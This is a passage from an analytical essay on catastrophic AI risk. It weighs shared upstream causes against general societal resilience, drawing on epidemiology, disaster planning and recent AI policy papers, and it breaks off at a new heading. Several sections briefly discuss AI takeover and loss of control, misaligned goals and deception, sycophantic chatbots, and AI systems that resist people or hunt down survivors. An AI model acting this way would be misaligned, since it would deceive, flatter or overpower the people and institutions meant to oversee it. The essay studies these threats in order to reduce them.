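Work outside the companies is harder to speed up. By late May 2026, for example, open-source projects had patched few of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Legislatures are even slower. Premise 3 is therefore least convincing for biology and cyberattacks, where rich companies have concentrated their efforts and so far roughly kept up with their own models. It is more convincing for hazards whose safeguards depend on many separate organisations, and for those that no company has chosen to track.

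## Whether many hazards share a few upstream causes

General-purpose AI might pose endless hazards that come from only a few causes, much as one leaking roof can ruin everything stored beneath it. Mending the roof protects all of those things, along with anything put there later. If AI hazards are similar, acting on their causes would be better than building safeguards one at a time, and perhaps better than general resilience too.

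Civilization Emerging's *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk* presents the boldest version of this idea. It attributes every human-made catastrophic risk to two "generator functions": win-lose rivalry combined with ever more powerful technology, and complicated, fragile systems that wear out the natural world they depend on.

Public health offers a more careful precedent. Bruce Link and Jo Phelan wanted to explain why poorer people kept dying earlier even after the main diseases had changed completely. In their theory, which *Stigma as a Social Determinant of Health* summarises, money, knowledge and connections help people avoid whatever dangers exist at the time. When medicine closes one route from poverty to illness, another replaces it. *No Socioeconomic Inequalities in Mortality among Catholic Monks* supports the theory by studying a group whose members live in much the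 same conditions whatever their background. If competition between AI developers works as poverty does in this theory, then when one hazard is blocked, another will usually take its place.

### Tracing a hazard back

An upstream cause is a condition that contributes to many hazards. Competition between developers, for example, can lead to shorter safety tests and weaker security. With shorter tests, a developer could end up selling an AI system with goals it never intended. Weaker security makes it easier to steal a model, which the thieves could then use for a biological attack or a cyberattack.

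*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) applies a nuclear engineering method to AI. Its chains of causes start with the system's capabilities, knowledge and access, so an analyst would have to add an earlier step to include competition as a cause.

Some causes are necessary for a hazard to occur, while others only make it more likely. *Educational note* (Pearce and Vandenbroucke, 2019) gives the example of phenylketonuria, a disorder that damages intellectual development. It requires both certain genes and a diet high in phenylalanine, a component of protein. Almost everyone eats such a diet, so the disease looks entirely genetic, yet doctors prevent the damage by changing the diet. Alcohol, by contrast, makes breast cancer more likely, but people who never drink can get it too.

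An AI-assisted biological attack requires a capable model but not competition among AI companies, since a company with no rivals could also be careless. Even so, the cause that seems to explain a hazard best may not be the easiest to change, as with phenylketonuria, a genetic disorder treated mainly through diet.

### What halving a cause achieves

Suppose there are 20 equal hazards, and 15 of them can occur only through one cause. Halving that cause halves the risk from those 15:

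15/20 × 1/2 = 37.5 per cent of all the risk removed

If each hazard-specific safeguard removes 90 per cent of one hazard, society would need nine such safeguards to do as well. The 15 hazards can also include some that nobody has described, which no specific safeguard would cover.

The benefit is smaller if the hazards can also occur without the cause. If the cause only doubles the risk of each of the 15 hazards, halving the cause removes 18.75 per cent of the total risk.

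The risk reductions from tackling different causes also can't simply be added together. *The causal pie model* uses an example from the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman. A lamp needs a bulb, a wire, a switch, a power grid and a power source, and each is 100 per cent responsible for the light, for a total of 500 per cent. In the AI example, a second cause might also lie behind 15 of the 20 hazards, with ten hazards needing both causes. Halving both would then remove 62.5 per cent of the risk, rather than the 75 per cent found by adding the separate reductions, because the reductions overlap on those ten hazards.

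These sums assume that nothing else changes. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) criticises epidemiologists for making the same assumption when they estimate how many deaths obesity causes. Persuading people to eat better and exercise would affect death rates differently from giving them all liposuction, even if both made them equally slim. Similarly, a government could reduce competition in AI by merging the two leading companies or by requiring both to complete the same tests. The merger would create a more powerful company, and if it raised the risk of the other five hazards by half, the total reduction would fall from 37.5 to 25 per cent.

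### Four sources and six pathways

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, made an early attempt to group the dangers by cause. They named four sources:

- malicious use, where people deliberately do harm with AI
- an AI race, where competition pushes companies or armies to use unsafe systems
- organisational risks, where accidents come from complex systems and poor safety culture
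- rogue AIs, which people cannot control.

They describe these causes as intentional, structural, accidental and internal.

Hendrycks and colleagues also describe how the four sources of risk can make one another worse. In one example, a company in a race spends less on security, somebody leaks its model, and a criminal uses it. In another, a hurried research team mistakes making a model more capable for making it safer, which leaves less time to learn how to control it. They conclude that "broad" measures should accompany the targeted ones. Their examples show that such links are plausible, but not how much risk comes from each.

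*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) instead classes competition as one of several "risk amplifiers" that make every kind of risk more likely and more severe. The others include corporate indifference and failures to cooperate. This classification fits better, because competition usually does harm by changing how people build, test or use AI systems.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, traced one scenario for each of six risks.

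| Risk | Hazard | Event | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Model with the relevant capabilities | Release of a harmful agent | Mass injury and death |
| Cyberattack | Model with offensive capabilities | Attack | Damage to infrastructure and supply chains |
| Sudden loss of control | Superintelligent AI | AI makes biological weapons and drones | Human extinction |
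| Gradual loss of control | AI with general capabilities | AI replaces human workers | People lose autonomy |
| Environmental | Energy-hungry data centres | More use of high-carbon energy | Environmental damage |
| Geopolitical | Unstable relations between states | Almost any trigger | War |

Four of the six pathways start from what a model can do, which seems to support the idea of a shared cause, but the capabilities involved differ. In gradual loss of control, the hazard is the general usefulness that people want from AI, so Chin expects most protection to come later, from managing how society adopts AI and ensuring people can still meet their basic needs. Competition appears mainly in the geopolitical pathway, where an AI race raises tension between states.

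Chin calls an upstream focus "a necessary but insufficient condition" for managing these risks well. The exercise assigns no probabilities, and the scenario for sudden loss of control comes from a work of fiction, so four of the six pathways do not necessarily represent two-thirds of the risk.

### Five candidates

Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at weapons design or deception, contribute to biological attacks, cyberattacks and most forms of loss of control. They have little to do with some other hazards, such as carbon emissions or chatbots that encourage delusions, which a chatbot can do just by being fluent and agreeable. Developers are well placed to act on this cause, for example by restricting what a model can do, but useful and dangerous abilities are hard to separate. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how, in 2022, researchers made a very small change to an AI system for discovering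 safe drugs, so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had generated designs for 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, though these existed only on a computer.

Misaligned goals, which are aims that differ from what people intended, contribute to loss of control and to many smaller harms. A 2019 study examined software that American hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. The software used past spending to estimate need. Because hospitals had spent less on black patients than on equally ill white patients, it identified fewer than half of the black patients it should have. Chatbots that flatter deluded users may have a related problem, since training often rewards answers that people like. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, notes that a misaligned system may also use dangerous capabilities such as deception,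 so misaligned goals and dangerous capabilities overlap as causes.

Better alignment would do less to prevent deliberate misuse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a model can cause harm by correctly following a harmful instruction. Developers and researchers are the ones who can correct misaligned goals, but they do not yet have a reliable way to do so.

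The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated competition among the five most severe risks. An invented example shows how it can reduce safety. Two companies share a market worth £10 billion, and each earns £5 billion if both finish their safety tests. If only one skips the tests, it earns £6 billion after £1 billion in expected accident costs, and its rival earns £3 billion. If both skip, each earns £4 billion after the same costs. Each company earns more by skipping whatever its rival does, so both skip, and both earn less than if they had finished the tests.

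A £2 billion fine for skipping tests would make testing the better choice in every case, though the companies would compete as hard as before. Grey and Segerie give the drug industry as a real example. Drug companies compete fiercely but rarely cut safety to get ahead, because regulators require trials, injured patients can sue, and doctors prefer proven medicines. Governments can weaken the link between competition and carelessness without ending competition. This is much harder between rival states, which have no regulator above them. Reducing the pressure to cut safety also would not remove a terrorist's motives or make a model's goals easier to control.

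Wide access contributes to fraud, cyberattacks and biological misuse. It also lets the least cautious group decide for everyone. If each of 20 research teams had an independent 5 per cent chance of publishing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). A developer can limit access before release but has little control once people have downloaded copies. Limiting access also does not stop a system from escaping control inside the company that built it.

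Concentrated power makes mass surveillance and lasting dictatorship easier. It might also help AI systems take over, since a system working for a very powerful person or company would start with more power. It contributes much less to attacks by individuals or small groups. Courts, legislatures and competition authorities can act against concentrated power, but only while they remain independent.

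Restricting powerful AI to a few actors reduces the hazards of wide access but adds to those of concentrated power, and sharing it widely does the reverse. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that neither arrangement is automatically safe. A policy that treats either wide access or concentrated power as the root of the problem could easily make the hazards of the other worse.

### When harms feed one another

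Hazards can also be connected through their effects. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes how several harms caused by AI could make one another much worse and together lead to a catastrophe that permanently destroys humanity's potential. Bales assumes that nobody dominates the world at the start, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI system pursues its goals without limit.

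In Bales's account, the harms mainly interact by weakening society's ability to respond. Unemployment and inequality cause unrest, which makes governments less effective. Repeated emergencies use up money and staff, as Covid did in British hospitals. Rich people, protected by private clinics and gated communities, have less reason to fix the problems. Disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what the problems are. A society weakened in these ways might let a few people seize lasting power, hand most decisions to competing AI systems, or fail to stop an AI takeover it could otherwise have resisted.

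Suppose three harms would each cost £10 billion on their own, but each costs 20 per cent more for every other harm under way. Together they cost £42 billion instead of £30 billion. Preventing any one of them saves £18 billion, because the other two then cost £12 billion each. If all three still happened but did not raise each other's costs, the saving would be £12 billion.

A polycrisis therefore strengthens the case for general resilience as well as for upstream action, because the factor the harms share, a weakened society, comes after the hazards. Bales tentatively suggests working on both, by limiting the concentration of power and protecting society's ability to deal with problems cooperatively. He argues only that a polycrisis is plausible, and he deliberately focuses on how things could go wrong. He acknowledges that harms can also offset one another, as when a dramatic accident leads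 to rules that prevent other harms.

Harms can also coincide without one causing another. Imagine ten hospitals, each with a 1 per cent chance on any day that the AI system ordering its medicines will fail. If the hospitals use unrelated systems, one whose system fails can almost always borrow medicines from a neighbour. If all ten rely on the same model, their systems might all fail together one day in a hundred. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but no neighbour can help when the shared model fails. Using several suppliers would reduce this danger even if none were more reliable than the original.

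### Causes that are too broad or too loose

In 1986 the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up after rubber seals called O-rings failed. According to *Sociotechnical attributes of safe and unsafe work systems*, focusing on the seals risked hiding how costs and deadlines put pressure on the decision to launch. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations* warns of the opposite mistake, tracing the cause all the way back to rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. That rivalry did influence the accident, but NASA's managers could not have ended it, while they could have relaxed the launch schedule. Similarly, "competition" is too broad a target for AI policy, but a regulator or a company's board could reduce the pressure to release a model before its tests are finished.

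Other accidents have no single cause. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell and recovered within half an hour, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion in value. One large sell order started the fall, and high-speed trading programs made it much worse by reacting with more sales. Banning large orders would be a poor remedy, since markets exist partly to handle them. An automatic pause in trading would help in the next fall, whatever started it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops with more than 300 people, finds that AI risk arises from interactions between AI tools and the institutions that use them. It recommends resilience for the failures that remain after prevention, but not as an excuse to neglect preventable upstream risks.

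Any set of hazards can also be given a shared cause if the cause is described loosely enough. Levine notes that being over 15 could "explain" 100 per cent of breast cancer, which doesn't help doctors prevent it. Similarly, every AI hazard can be traced to "technology" or "human ambition". The two generator functions that Civilization Emerging proposes have this weakness, because they are meant to explain all human-made catastrophes and the remedy is a new kind of civilisation. A more useful description would apply to only some hazards and specify who could change the cause.

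Defining a cause more narrowly makes it easier to act on, but may also reduce protection against hazards that nobody has listed. Requiring companies to finish their safety tests before release would weaken the effect of competition on known dangers, but it would probably have done little about chatbot-related delusions, because hardly anyone was testing for them.

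## What general resilience consists of and what it cannot stop

Some harms will get past both the safeguards and the work on shared causes. The damage they do to people then depends on how much spare staff, money and equipment a society has. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky wrote the best-known defence of relying on such reserves, *Searching for Safety* (1988), during debate about the dangers of nuclear power and toxic chemicals.

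### Anticipation and resilience

Wildavsky contrasted anticipation with resilience. Anticipation means predicting a danger and preventing it. Resilience means coping with a danger once it has appeared, even if nobody expected it, and learning from the experience. A town that builds a flood wall relies on anticipation. If it spends the money on an emergency crew and a reserve fund instead, it relies on resilience, and the crew can also respond to fires. His definition of resilience is narrower than the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which includes resisting a shock before it arrives.

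His main argument was about the cost of guarding against dangers that never come. Suppose a town faces 20 possible dangers, and a safeguard against each costs £1 million. Only two of the dangers will happen, but nobody knows which. Guarding against all of them costs £20 million, of which £18 million is wasted. A crew and fund that could deal with any two cost £5 million, but because they act late, each disaster does some damage that a safeguard would have prevented. If that extra damage is £3 million per disaster, relying on resilience costs £11 million in total. The two strategies cost the same when the extra damage reaches £7.5 million per disaster, and above that the safeguards are cheaper.

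Wildavsky recommended anticipation where people can predict a danger reliably and know how to prevent it, but he thought governments claimed that knowledge far too often. He also argued that wealth and technical knowledge make people safer in general, so a society that forbids every risky innovation also loses some protection. The weak point is that learning by trial and error requires errors small enough to survive. If one of the 20 dangers would destroy the town, a reserve fund spent afterward could not save it.

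### An attack on the power grid

Bernardi and colleagues apply their three kinds of adaptation (avoidance, defence and remedy) to the example of a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. State hackers have already cut off electricity in Ukrainian cities without AI. AI could let much smaller groups do the same.

Avoidance could mean governments agreeing to track and prosecute cyberterrorists together, and getting better at spotting intruders before they act. Defence might mean using AI to find and repair flaws in the grid's software, or having companies warn one another about attacks. Remedy starts once the power is off. Hospitals switch to their own generators, engineers restart the grid as they have practised, and a compensation scheme spreads the cost.

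The later a measure acts, the less it usually depends on the cause. Generators and practised engineers help after a cyberattack or an ice storm, whereas a treaty on cyberterrorism does nothing about the storm. The same is true of election manipulation. Software that detects AI-generated video helps only against fakes, but a country can rerun a tainted election, as Malawi and Serbia have done, however it was manipulated. But these more general measures start only after somebody has been hurt.

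Bernardi and colleagues recommend a three-step cycle to keep such measures up to date. For the grid, people would first forecast what attackers with AI could do. They would then compare possible responses by cost, effectiveness and any harm to useful activities, ideally with trials. Finally, they would put the best responses into practice and start again. Two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, acted on a forecast like the one in the first step when they invested in hardening infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws became widespread.

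The cycle can be very slow. Countries took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. AI is a harder case because its part in a harm is often indirect and some damage may be permanent by the time the first cycle ends. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of job losses that grow into mass discontent and instability, which would be harder to deal with than the initial job losses.

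### Six working parts

The table lists six parts of general resilience that a society would buy or organise. Most of the examples come from Jackson's RAND paper, which covers what individuals, companies, infrastructure operators and governments could each do.

| Part | Example | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | Extra nurses, or a month's stock of medicines | The emergency outlasts the stock |
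| Backups | Manual controls at a water plant that normally relies on AI | Nobody remembers how to use them |
| Detection | A public hotline for reports of misbehaving AI | The harm builds up too slowly for anyone to notice |
| Emergency authority | A legal power to disconnect a data centre | Nobody can tell which system to disconnect |
| Trusted communication | Officials whom people believe, with radios that work without AI | Earlier failures have used up the trust |
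| Recovery funds | Insurance and compensation | Everyone claims at once |

Some resilience measures are cheap. A person who lets an AI agent manage their money can keep a second bank account that the agent cannot touch, and still pay the rent if the agent empties the first. A company can cap the number of orders an agent may place in an hour, which limits the damage from any fault that makes the agent place too many.

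Emergency authority is probably the least developed of the six. Firefighters may cut the power to a burning building without asking permission. If officials suspected that an AI agent in a data centre was disrupting the local grid, they might have no clear right to switch the agent off. They might also be unable to find it, because many customers' systems run in the same building and the operator may not know which one is responsible. Shutting down the whole centre could cut off an unrelated hospital or bank. Jackson recommends settling the legal question in advance and building data centres so that operators can isolate one customer at a time.

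Private insurers may not be willing to fund recovery from AI accidents. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, there was serious concern that insurers would stop covering terrorism because they could not estimate how often attacks would happen or how much they would cost. Insurers know even less about AI accidents, so a government may have to promise to cover the largest losses and any that private companies won't insure.

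The parts also depend on one another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because airline staff could not get to work by road or rail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this example to warn that weakness in one area can undermine preparations in another.

### Which measures are general

The same report groups its examples of resilience measures under biological and chemical attacks, cyberattacks, and fake or manipulative content, with a further group for cross-cutting measures. Sorting the main examples by how much anyone has to know about the danger in advance groups them differently.

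| Works against a named threat | Works against many causes of one kind of damage | Works against many kinds of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders and checking who placed them | Contact tracing and quarantine | People who can take over when an AI system fails |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Networks that detect outbreaks early | Plans for restoring services after an emergency |
| Software that detects AI-generated content | Stockpiles of general medical equipment | Insurance |
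| Legal liability for undisclosed fakes | Offline copies of data | |
| A second proof of identity at login | Separate networks with backup systems | |

Many measures that people call resilience are therefore safeguards against specific hazards. DNA screening is the clearest example. It may well be among the most valuable items in the table, but it does not help a government prepare for a blackout.

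The right column is the shortest, and its entries are rather vague. The report's other cross-cutting measures, such as public education, outside audits, simulations and new standards, could belong in either the right or the left column, depending on what people teach, check or simulate. A simulation of AI's effects on society can explore only what its designers think of including. According to the report, judging any resilience measure requires further analysis of the foreseen harm and how it might come about, which is hard to do for harms that nobody has foreseen.

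Unemployment insurance, which the report suggests as a way to absorb job losses from AI, is a better model of general resilience. It pays people who lose their jobs, whether their employer bought an AI system, lost a big customer or had a fire. Many countries already have it, and they did not need to understand AI to set it up.

### Planning for consequences

Emergency planners use all-hazards planning to prepare for disasters without knowing what will cause them. They start with the tasks that most disasters create, such as warning, moving and feeding people, treating the injured and restoring power. US federal guidance recommends a basic plan, a section for each of these tasks, and shorter sections for hazards that need special measures, such as a leak from a chemical plant.

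A town that plans for ten hazards and eight emergency jobs, such as running a shelter, would need 80 plans if it wrote one for each job in each disaster. With the all-hazards method, it needs eight job plans and at most ten short additions for specific hazards. If an eleventh hazard appears without warning, the town has no addition for it but can still use its plan for running a shelter. The method still uses a list of threats, but depends less on the list being complete.

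Jackson expects much of this capacity to carry over to AI accidents whose effects resemble those of other emergencies. He compares two widespread power cuts. After a thunderstorm, crews remove fallen trees and repair the lines. If a faulty AI system has made the grid unstable, somebody has to find the system and shut it down, then clear "information debris" out of the power company's computers. For the first few hours, responders need the same generators, shelters and ambulances in both cases. After that, the storm plan is little help with the AI failure, so all-hazards planning mostly gives people time to work out what has happened.

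### Preparedness and deaths from Covid-19

The Covid pandemic severely tested general capacity. In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index, which rated, on a 100-point scale, how well 195 countries could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. New Zealand came 35th with 54. By the end of 2021, the United States had recorded about 2,500 Covid deaths per million people, and New Zealand about ten.

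New Zealand is a remote island country that closed its borders, so the comparison is unfair. But the index was also a poor predictor across larger groups of countries. In a 2022 study in *The Lancet*, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators estimated infections in 177 countries and territories up to September 2021. After they adjusted for factors such as the age of the population, the index and similar measures of preparedness had no meaningful association with infection rates or with the share of infected people who died.

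Trust predicted infection rates better. Countries where more people trusted the government, and especially one another, had lower rates. Denmark ranks higher than about three-quarters of countries on both measures. The researchers calculated that infections worldwide would have been about 13 per cent lower if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust in government, and about 40 per cent lower if every country had at least its level of trust between people. Those figures assume that trust caused the difference. It could have, since people who trust official advice and their neighbours are more likely to stay at home when asked, but trusting countries also differ from others in many ways that are hard to measure.

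In a later study, published in 2023, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues used excess deaths, the number above what a normal year would bring, because poorer countries had missed many Covid deaths in their official counts. After also adjusting for age, they found that countries with higher scores on the index tended to have lower excess mortality. Preparedness therefore seems to have helped, and part of the index's apparent failure came from bad death counts and the older populations of rich countries.

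The index measured what countries had, not how well they would use it. The United States had some of the world's best laboratories, but the first test kits its disease-control agency sent out were faulty. Plans and equipment are also much easier to measure than the willingness of millions of people to cooperate, which a government cannot buy in an emergency.

The evidence from natural disasters is more encouraging. The economist Matthew Kahn found in 2005 that richer countries had about as many natural disasters as poorer ones but fewer deaths from them, as Wildavsky would have expected. Some of that advantage comes from specific protection, such as earthquake-resistant buildings. Overall, general capacity seems to help, though less reliably than its supporters suggest. The part of it that mattered most in the pandemic may also be the hardest to create deliberately.

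### Two cases for resilience to AI

In a RAND paper published in July 2026, Jackson argues that resilience could determine which countries gain most from AI. He reasons that AI continually produces harms as well as benefits, so a country that develops advanced AI later but suffers less damage can overtake the leader.

He illustrates this with a country that suffers 5 per cent less damage from AI than the leader. Suppose AI is worth £100 billion a year to each country and does £90 billion of damage a year in the one that gets it first. The leader gains £10 billion a year. The rival starts three years later but suffers £85.5 billion of damage a year and gains £14.5 billion, so its total gains catch up with the leader's a little under ten years after the leader began. If the leader's damage were £102 billion a year, it would lose £2 billion a year, while the rival would gain £3.1 billion.

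The advantage is real only if resilience costs less than it saves. In the first case, spending £5 billion a year on the measures would outweigh the £4.5 billion they save. Jackson's scenarios are deliberately simple, and he has no data on what the measures would cost.

Another of his arguments applies more directly to unlisted hazards. Most resilience measures work even when nobody knows who or what caused an attack, while many other responses have to wait until somebody does. A hospital's generator starts whether the power failed because of a hostile state, a criminal or an AI agent acting on its own. Much of the spending would also be useful if the AI threat never arrived. For example, better preparation for engineered diseases helps against natural ones.

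Jackson sets aside scenarios of extinction and global destruction. He argues for a way to live with frequent, survivable accidents, and says this is not an argument against prevention. His paper supports ordinary resilience spending well, but it does little to show that resilience would reduce the largest risks.

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, makes a narrower and more urgent case about critical infrastructure in the United States, where AI is becoming essential to running the energy grid, transport and communications. AI in turn needs data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications. A power cut could therefore disable the AI system that the grid company needs to restore the power, unless the company has kept another way to do it.

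Pendleton and colleagues compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, which has exposed them to cyberattacks ever since. An AI failure at a bank might send a customer a needless fraud alert, but one at a water company might cut off the water supply. They also expect AI to replace workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in. They want operators to act now because redesigning a system after it has come to depend on AI may be far too expensive. Their point about timing is persuasive, since a water company can easily keep its manual valves while it still has staff who use them, but would find it hard to bring back both the valves and the staff ten years later.

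Companies have weak reasons to pay for any of this on their own. A firm that protects itself can still be harmed by a careless supplier, so each may wait for the others to act first. Public and charitable funding is either small or hard to trace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions seed grants from the UK AI Security Institute totalling up to £4 million. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include AI resilience, but the report does not give the amount for resilience. For comparison, the companies behind Stargate, a single data-centre project, have pledged $500 billion over four years.

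### Attempts to measure it

A government trying to become more resilient needs a way to measure its progress. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators for AI risks under three headings. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make a country easier to harm, such as poor public health. Coping capacity covers what the country can use in the immediate aftermath of an incident, such as emergency services. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training security specialists and screening DNA orders.

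The worked example covers cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks. The only indicators that apply to both are background conditions, such as national income, tax revenue, the fairness of public services, democracy and peace. Every indicator of coping and adaptive capacity is specific to one of the two risks. So the framework's only general measures are of how rich, peaceful and well run a country is, which is close to Wildavsky's view of safety but gives an emergency planner little to act on.

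Gandhi and colleagues applied the framework to Australia using public data and found several things to improve, including medical stockpiles and the government's own cybersecurity. They did not calculate an overall score, and could not say whether Australia was resilient enough, because they had no ideal level or other countries' results to compare it with. For biological risks they drew on the Global Health Security Index, whose detailed sub-scores they found useful, though the index's record in the pandemic is a reason to be careful with them.

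In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) adapted the framework to companies that supply AI agents. They chose 16 indicators, such as whether a company can halt an agent quickly and whether it repairs the harm its agents cause. They then searched 21 public Microsoft documents for 306 keywords and kept 142 relevant passages.

Microsoft's documents were strongest on measures that fit its products, such as security tools and systems for identifying agents. They were weaker on commitments that could cost it money or expose it to blame, including emergency shutdowns, compensation for people harmed and public reports of incidents. Its guidance left customers with much of the responsibility for safe use. Simons and colleagues warn that "resilience" can become a buzzword for making everyone else adjust to whatever a company releases. Their method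 measures what Microsoft has published, so it may miss measures the company takes privately and give it credit for ones it carries out badly. Nobody has yet tested whether companies whose documents cover these measures better have fewer or milder accidents.

Counting plans and policies is an indirect measure. A more direct one comes from earthquake engineering, where Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed in 2003 to track how far a service falls after a shock and how long it takes to recover:

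loss of resilience = sum over time of (100 − percentage of normal service)

Suppose an attack cuts a hospital to 40 per cent of its normal work, and it recovers steadily over ten days. The loss is ½ × 60 × 10 = 300 percentage-point days, equal to three full days of work. If spare equipment keeps the hospital at 70 per cent and it recovers in six days, the loss is ½ × 30 × 6 = 90 percentage-point days, or less than one full day of work. Both a smaller fall and a faster recovery reduce the loss. Planners can estimate the loss before a disaster by switching off a system in an exercise and timing the staff's response, which would probably reveal more than searching the hospital's documents. The result applies only to the failure they rehearsed.

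### Resilience to what?

That limit leads to the objection that nobody can be resilient in general. A water tank, for example, protects a village from drought but not from measles. Simons and colleagues agree that resilience exists only as resilience to a given threat, but they also say that building it does not depend on listing failures in advance.

General resilience can prepare people for a kind of damage without anyone having to predict its cause. A village with a full water tank can cope with a drought, a broken pump or a poisoned river. Cash, trained staff and factories that can change what they make are more flexible still, because people can decide how to use them after the shock. In January 2020, Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public, using a method it had developed before anyone knew the virus existed. Testing and production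 still took most of the rest of the year.

The objection therefore narrows the claim but doesn't refute it. General resilience means resilience to a wide but limited range of shocks. Moderna's method could be used against a new virus, but not against a cyberattack.

### Protection that brings new weaknesses

Hardening a system against familiar shocks can make it more fragile when a new one arrives. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. The computers' owners had installed the software to protect themselves from hackers, and computers without it kept working.

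Backups can fail in the same way. After the 2011 earthquake, the emergency generators at the Fukushima nuclear plant started as intended, but the tsunami then flooded most of them. Perrow thought each extra safety device could also introduce new and unexpected failures. AI will make the problem worse if companies use the same few models to run their systems, watch for faults and make repairs.

General resilience relies on spare capacity and on backups that differ from the main system, since adding more of the same protection can repeat its faults. A pharmacist with a printed list is slower than an AI system that manages a hospital's drugs, but won't fail for the same reason. Regularly practicing for failures helps expose hidden weaknesses. Netflix, for example, has used a program that switches off the company's servers at random, so its engineers have to design a service that keeps running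 without them.

This reply is sound but expensive, because manual fallbacks are usually less efficient than the AI they back up. A company under pressure to cut costs will be tempted to get rid of them after a few years without a failure. Variety also makes it less likely that everything will be disabled at once, but it cannot rule that out.

### Harm that nobody recovers from

Resilience depends on people surviving the disaster, since stockpiles are useless if everyone is dead. In the hospital formula, service would fall to zero after human extinction and never recover, so the loss would keep growing forever.

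In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg explain how resilience could still reduce the risk. They divide the route to extinction into three stages:

chance of extinction = chance that a disaster starts × chance that it then becomes global × chance that a global disaster kills everyone

Multiplying invented chances of 10, 20 and 5 per cent for the three stages gives 0.1 per cent. Halving any one of them halves the result. Stored food, isolated refuges and the knowledge needed to restart farming act on the third stage. They could be valuable in a pandemic or a nuclear winter, when scattered survivors might otherwise die of hunger or cold.

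Refuges would do much less against an AI system whose goal was to leave no survivors. Such a system could search for them, so the third chance might be 90 per cent instead of 5. If refuges reduced it from 90 per cent to 80, the overall risk would fall by only a ninth. Almost all the reduction in risk would have to come before the disaster became global.

Permanent loss of control raises the same difficulty even if everyone lives. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that government agencies could remove harmful AI systems from important positions, much as competition authorities break up companies. That works only while the agencies still have the power to remove the systems and there are still people who can do the systems' jobs. Being able to manage without data centres also helps only before control is permanently lost.

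The critics are mostly right about this objection. General resilience can make a serious event less likely to become a final one, especially when the event has no intent behind it, like a disease or a famine. But it offers no recovery from a final event, and it is a poor substitute for prevention when AI systems actively resist people.

### Opponents who learn

Criminals, hostile states and some AI systems differ from storms in that they might read an emergency plan, and they can then target whatever it depends on. For example, ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment, often try to destroy the backups first, because a victim with good backups has little reason to pay.

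How much a protective measure helps depends on whether harm strikes at random or an attacker chooses the target. Suppose nine hospitals each have a 10 per cent chance of failing under a severe shock, and a tenth has a 50 per cent chance. A shock that strikes one of them at random causes a failure 14 per cent of the time. An attacker who knows which hospital is weakest succeeds 50 per cent of the time. Halving the risk at the nine better hospitals reduces the first figure to 9.5 per cent but leaves the second at 50 per cent. An average score for national resilience can therefore be badly misleading when the threat is an attacker.

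Strengthening the weakest sites first helps, as does keeping some preparations out of attackers' reach. For example, an intruder on a network cannot delete a backup stored offline. Attackers also find it harder to plan against reserves not yet committed to a particular use. If victims recover quickly, an attack achieves less, which may deter some attackers. Bernardi and colleagues count this kind of deterrence, along with the threat of punishment, as a form of avoidance.

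Deterrence works best against people who want money or fear prison. It works less well against a group that wants destruction for its own sake, and a misaligned AI system might not respond to punishment. An AI system could also look for gaps in thousands of hospitals' emergency plans every day, while the hospitals may test those plans only once or twice a year. Unless defenders can find and repair weaknesses at a similar pace, each new one will draw on the same spare staff and money, which can run out.

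## Whether general-purpose AI offers equally open-ended defence

Attackers can use AI to look for gaps in thousands of hospitals' defences, but the hospitals can also use it to find and close those gaps. If general-purpose AI has too many uses for anyone to list all the harms it could do, the same may be true of the ways it could protect people.

### The symmetry argument

A model's general abilities, such as reading code, designing molecules and carrying out long tasks, create hazards that nobody planned. Defenders can use the same abilities, so a system general enough to create unforeseen hazards should also be able to find unforeseen defences.

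If this symmetry argument is right, it weakens the claim that safeguards cannot keep pace, because a general model can start work on a new danger as soon as somebody describes it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives defenders early use of the company's Mythos Preview model, is a small example. The partners wanted the model mainly for finding software flaws, but Anthropic reported in May 2026 that the model also helped one bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

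Some hazards may have no defence for AI to find. A better chemist on Nielsen's imagined magnesium planet might discover how to set the sands alight but find no way to put them out. Attackers and defenders are most nearly equal in what they can discover. Most of the defenders' difficulties come after discovery, because a defence has to be ready before the attack and reach the people who need it, which takes much more than intelligence.

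### Who gains more from the same tool

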